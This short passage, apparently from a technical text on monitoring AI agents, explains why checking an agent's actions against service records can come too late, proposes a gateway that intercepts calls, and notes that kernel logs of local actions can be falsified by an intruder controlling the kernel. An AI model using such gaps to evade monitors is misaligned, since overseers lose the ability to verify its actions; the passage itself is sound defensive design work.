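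Comparisons like these often come too late to prevent harm, because a service may take minutes to release its records. For urgent decisions, the monitor needs a gateway that receives the call before the service does. Actions on the agent's own machine are even harder to confirm. A kernel log like Nitro's can show that a process opened or deleted a file, but an intruder who controls the kernel can falsify all later entries, and no outside service has a record to compare with them.
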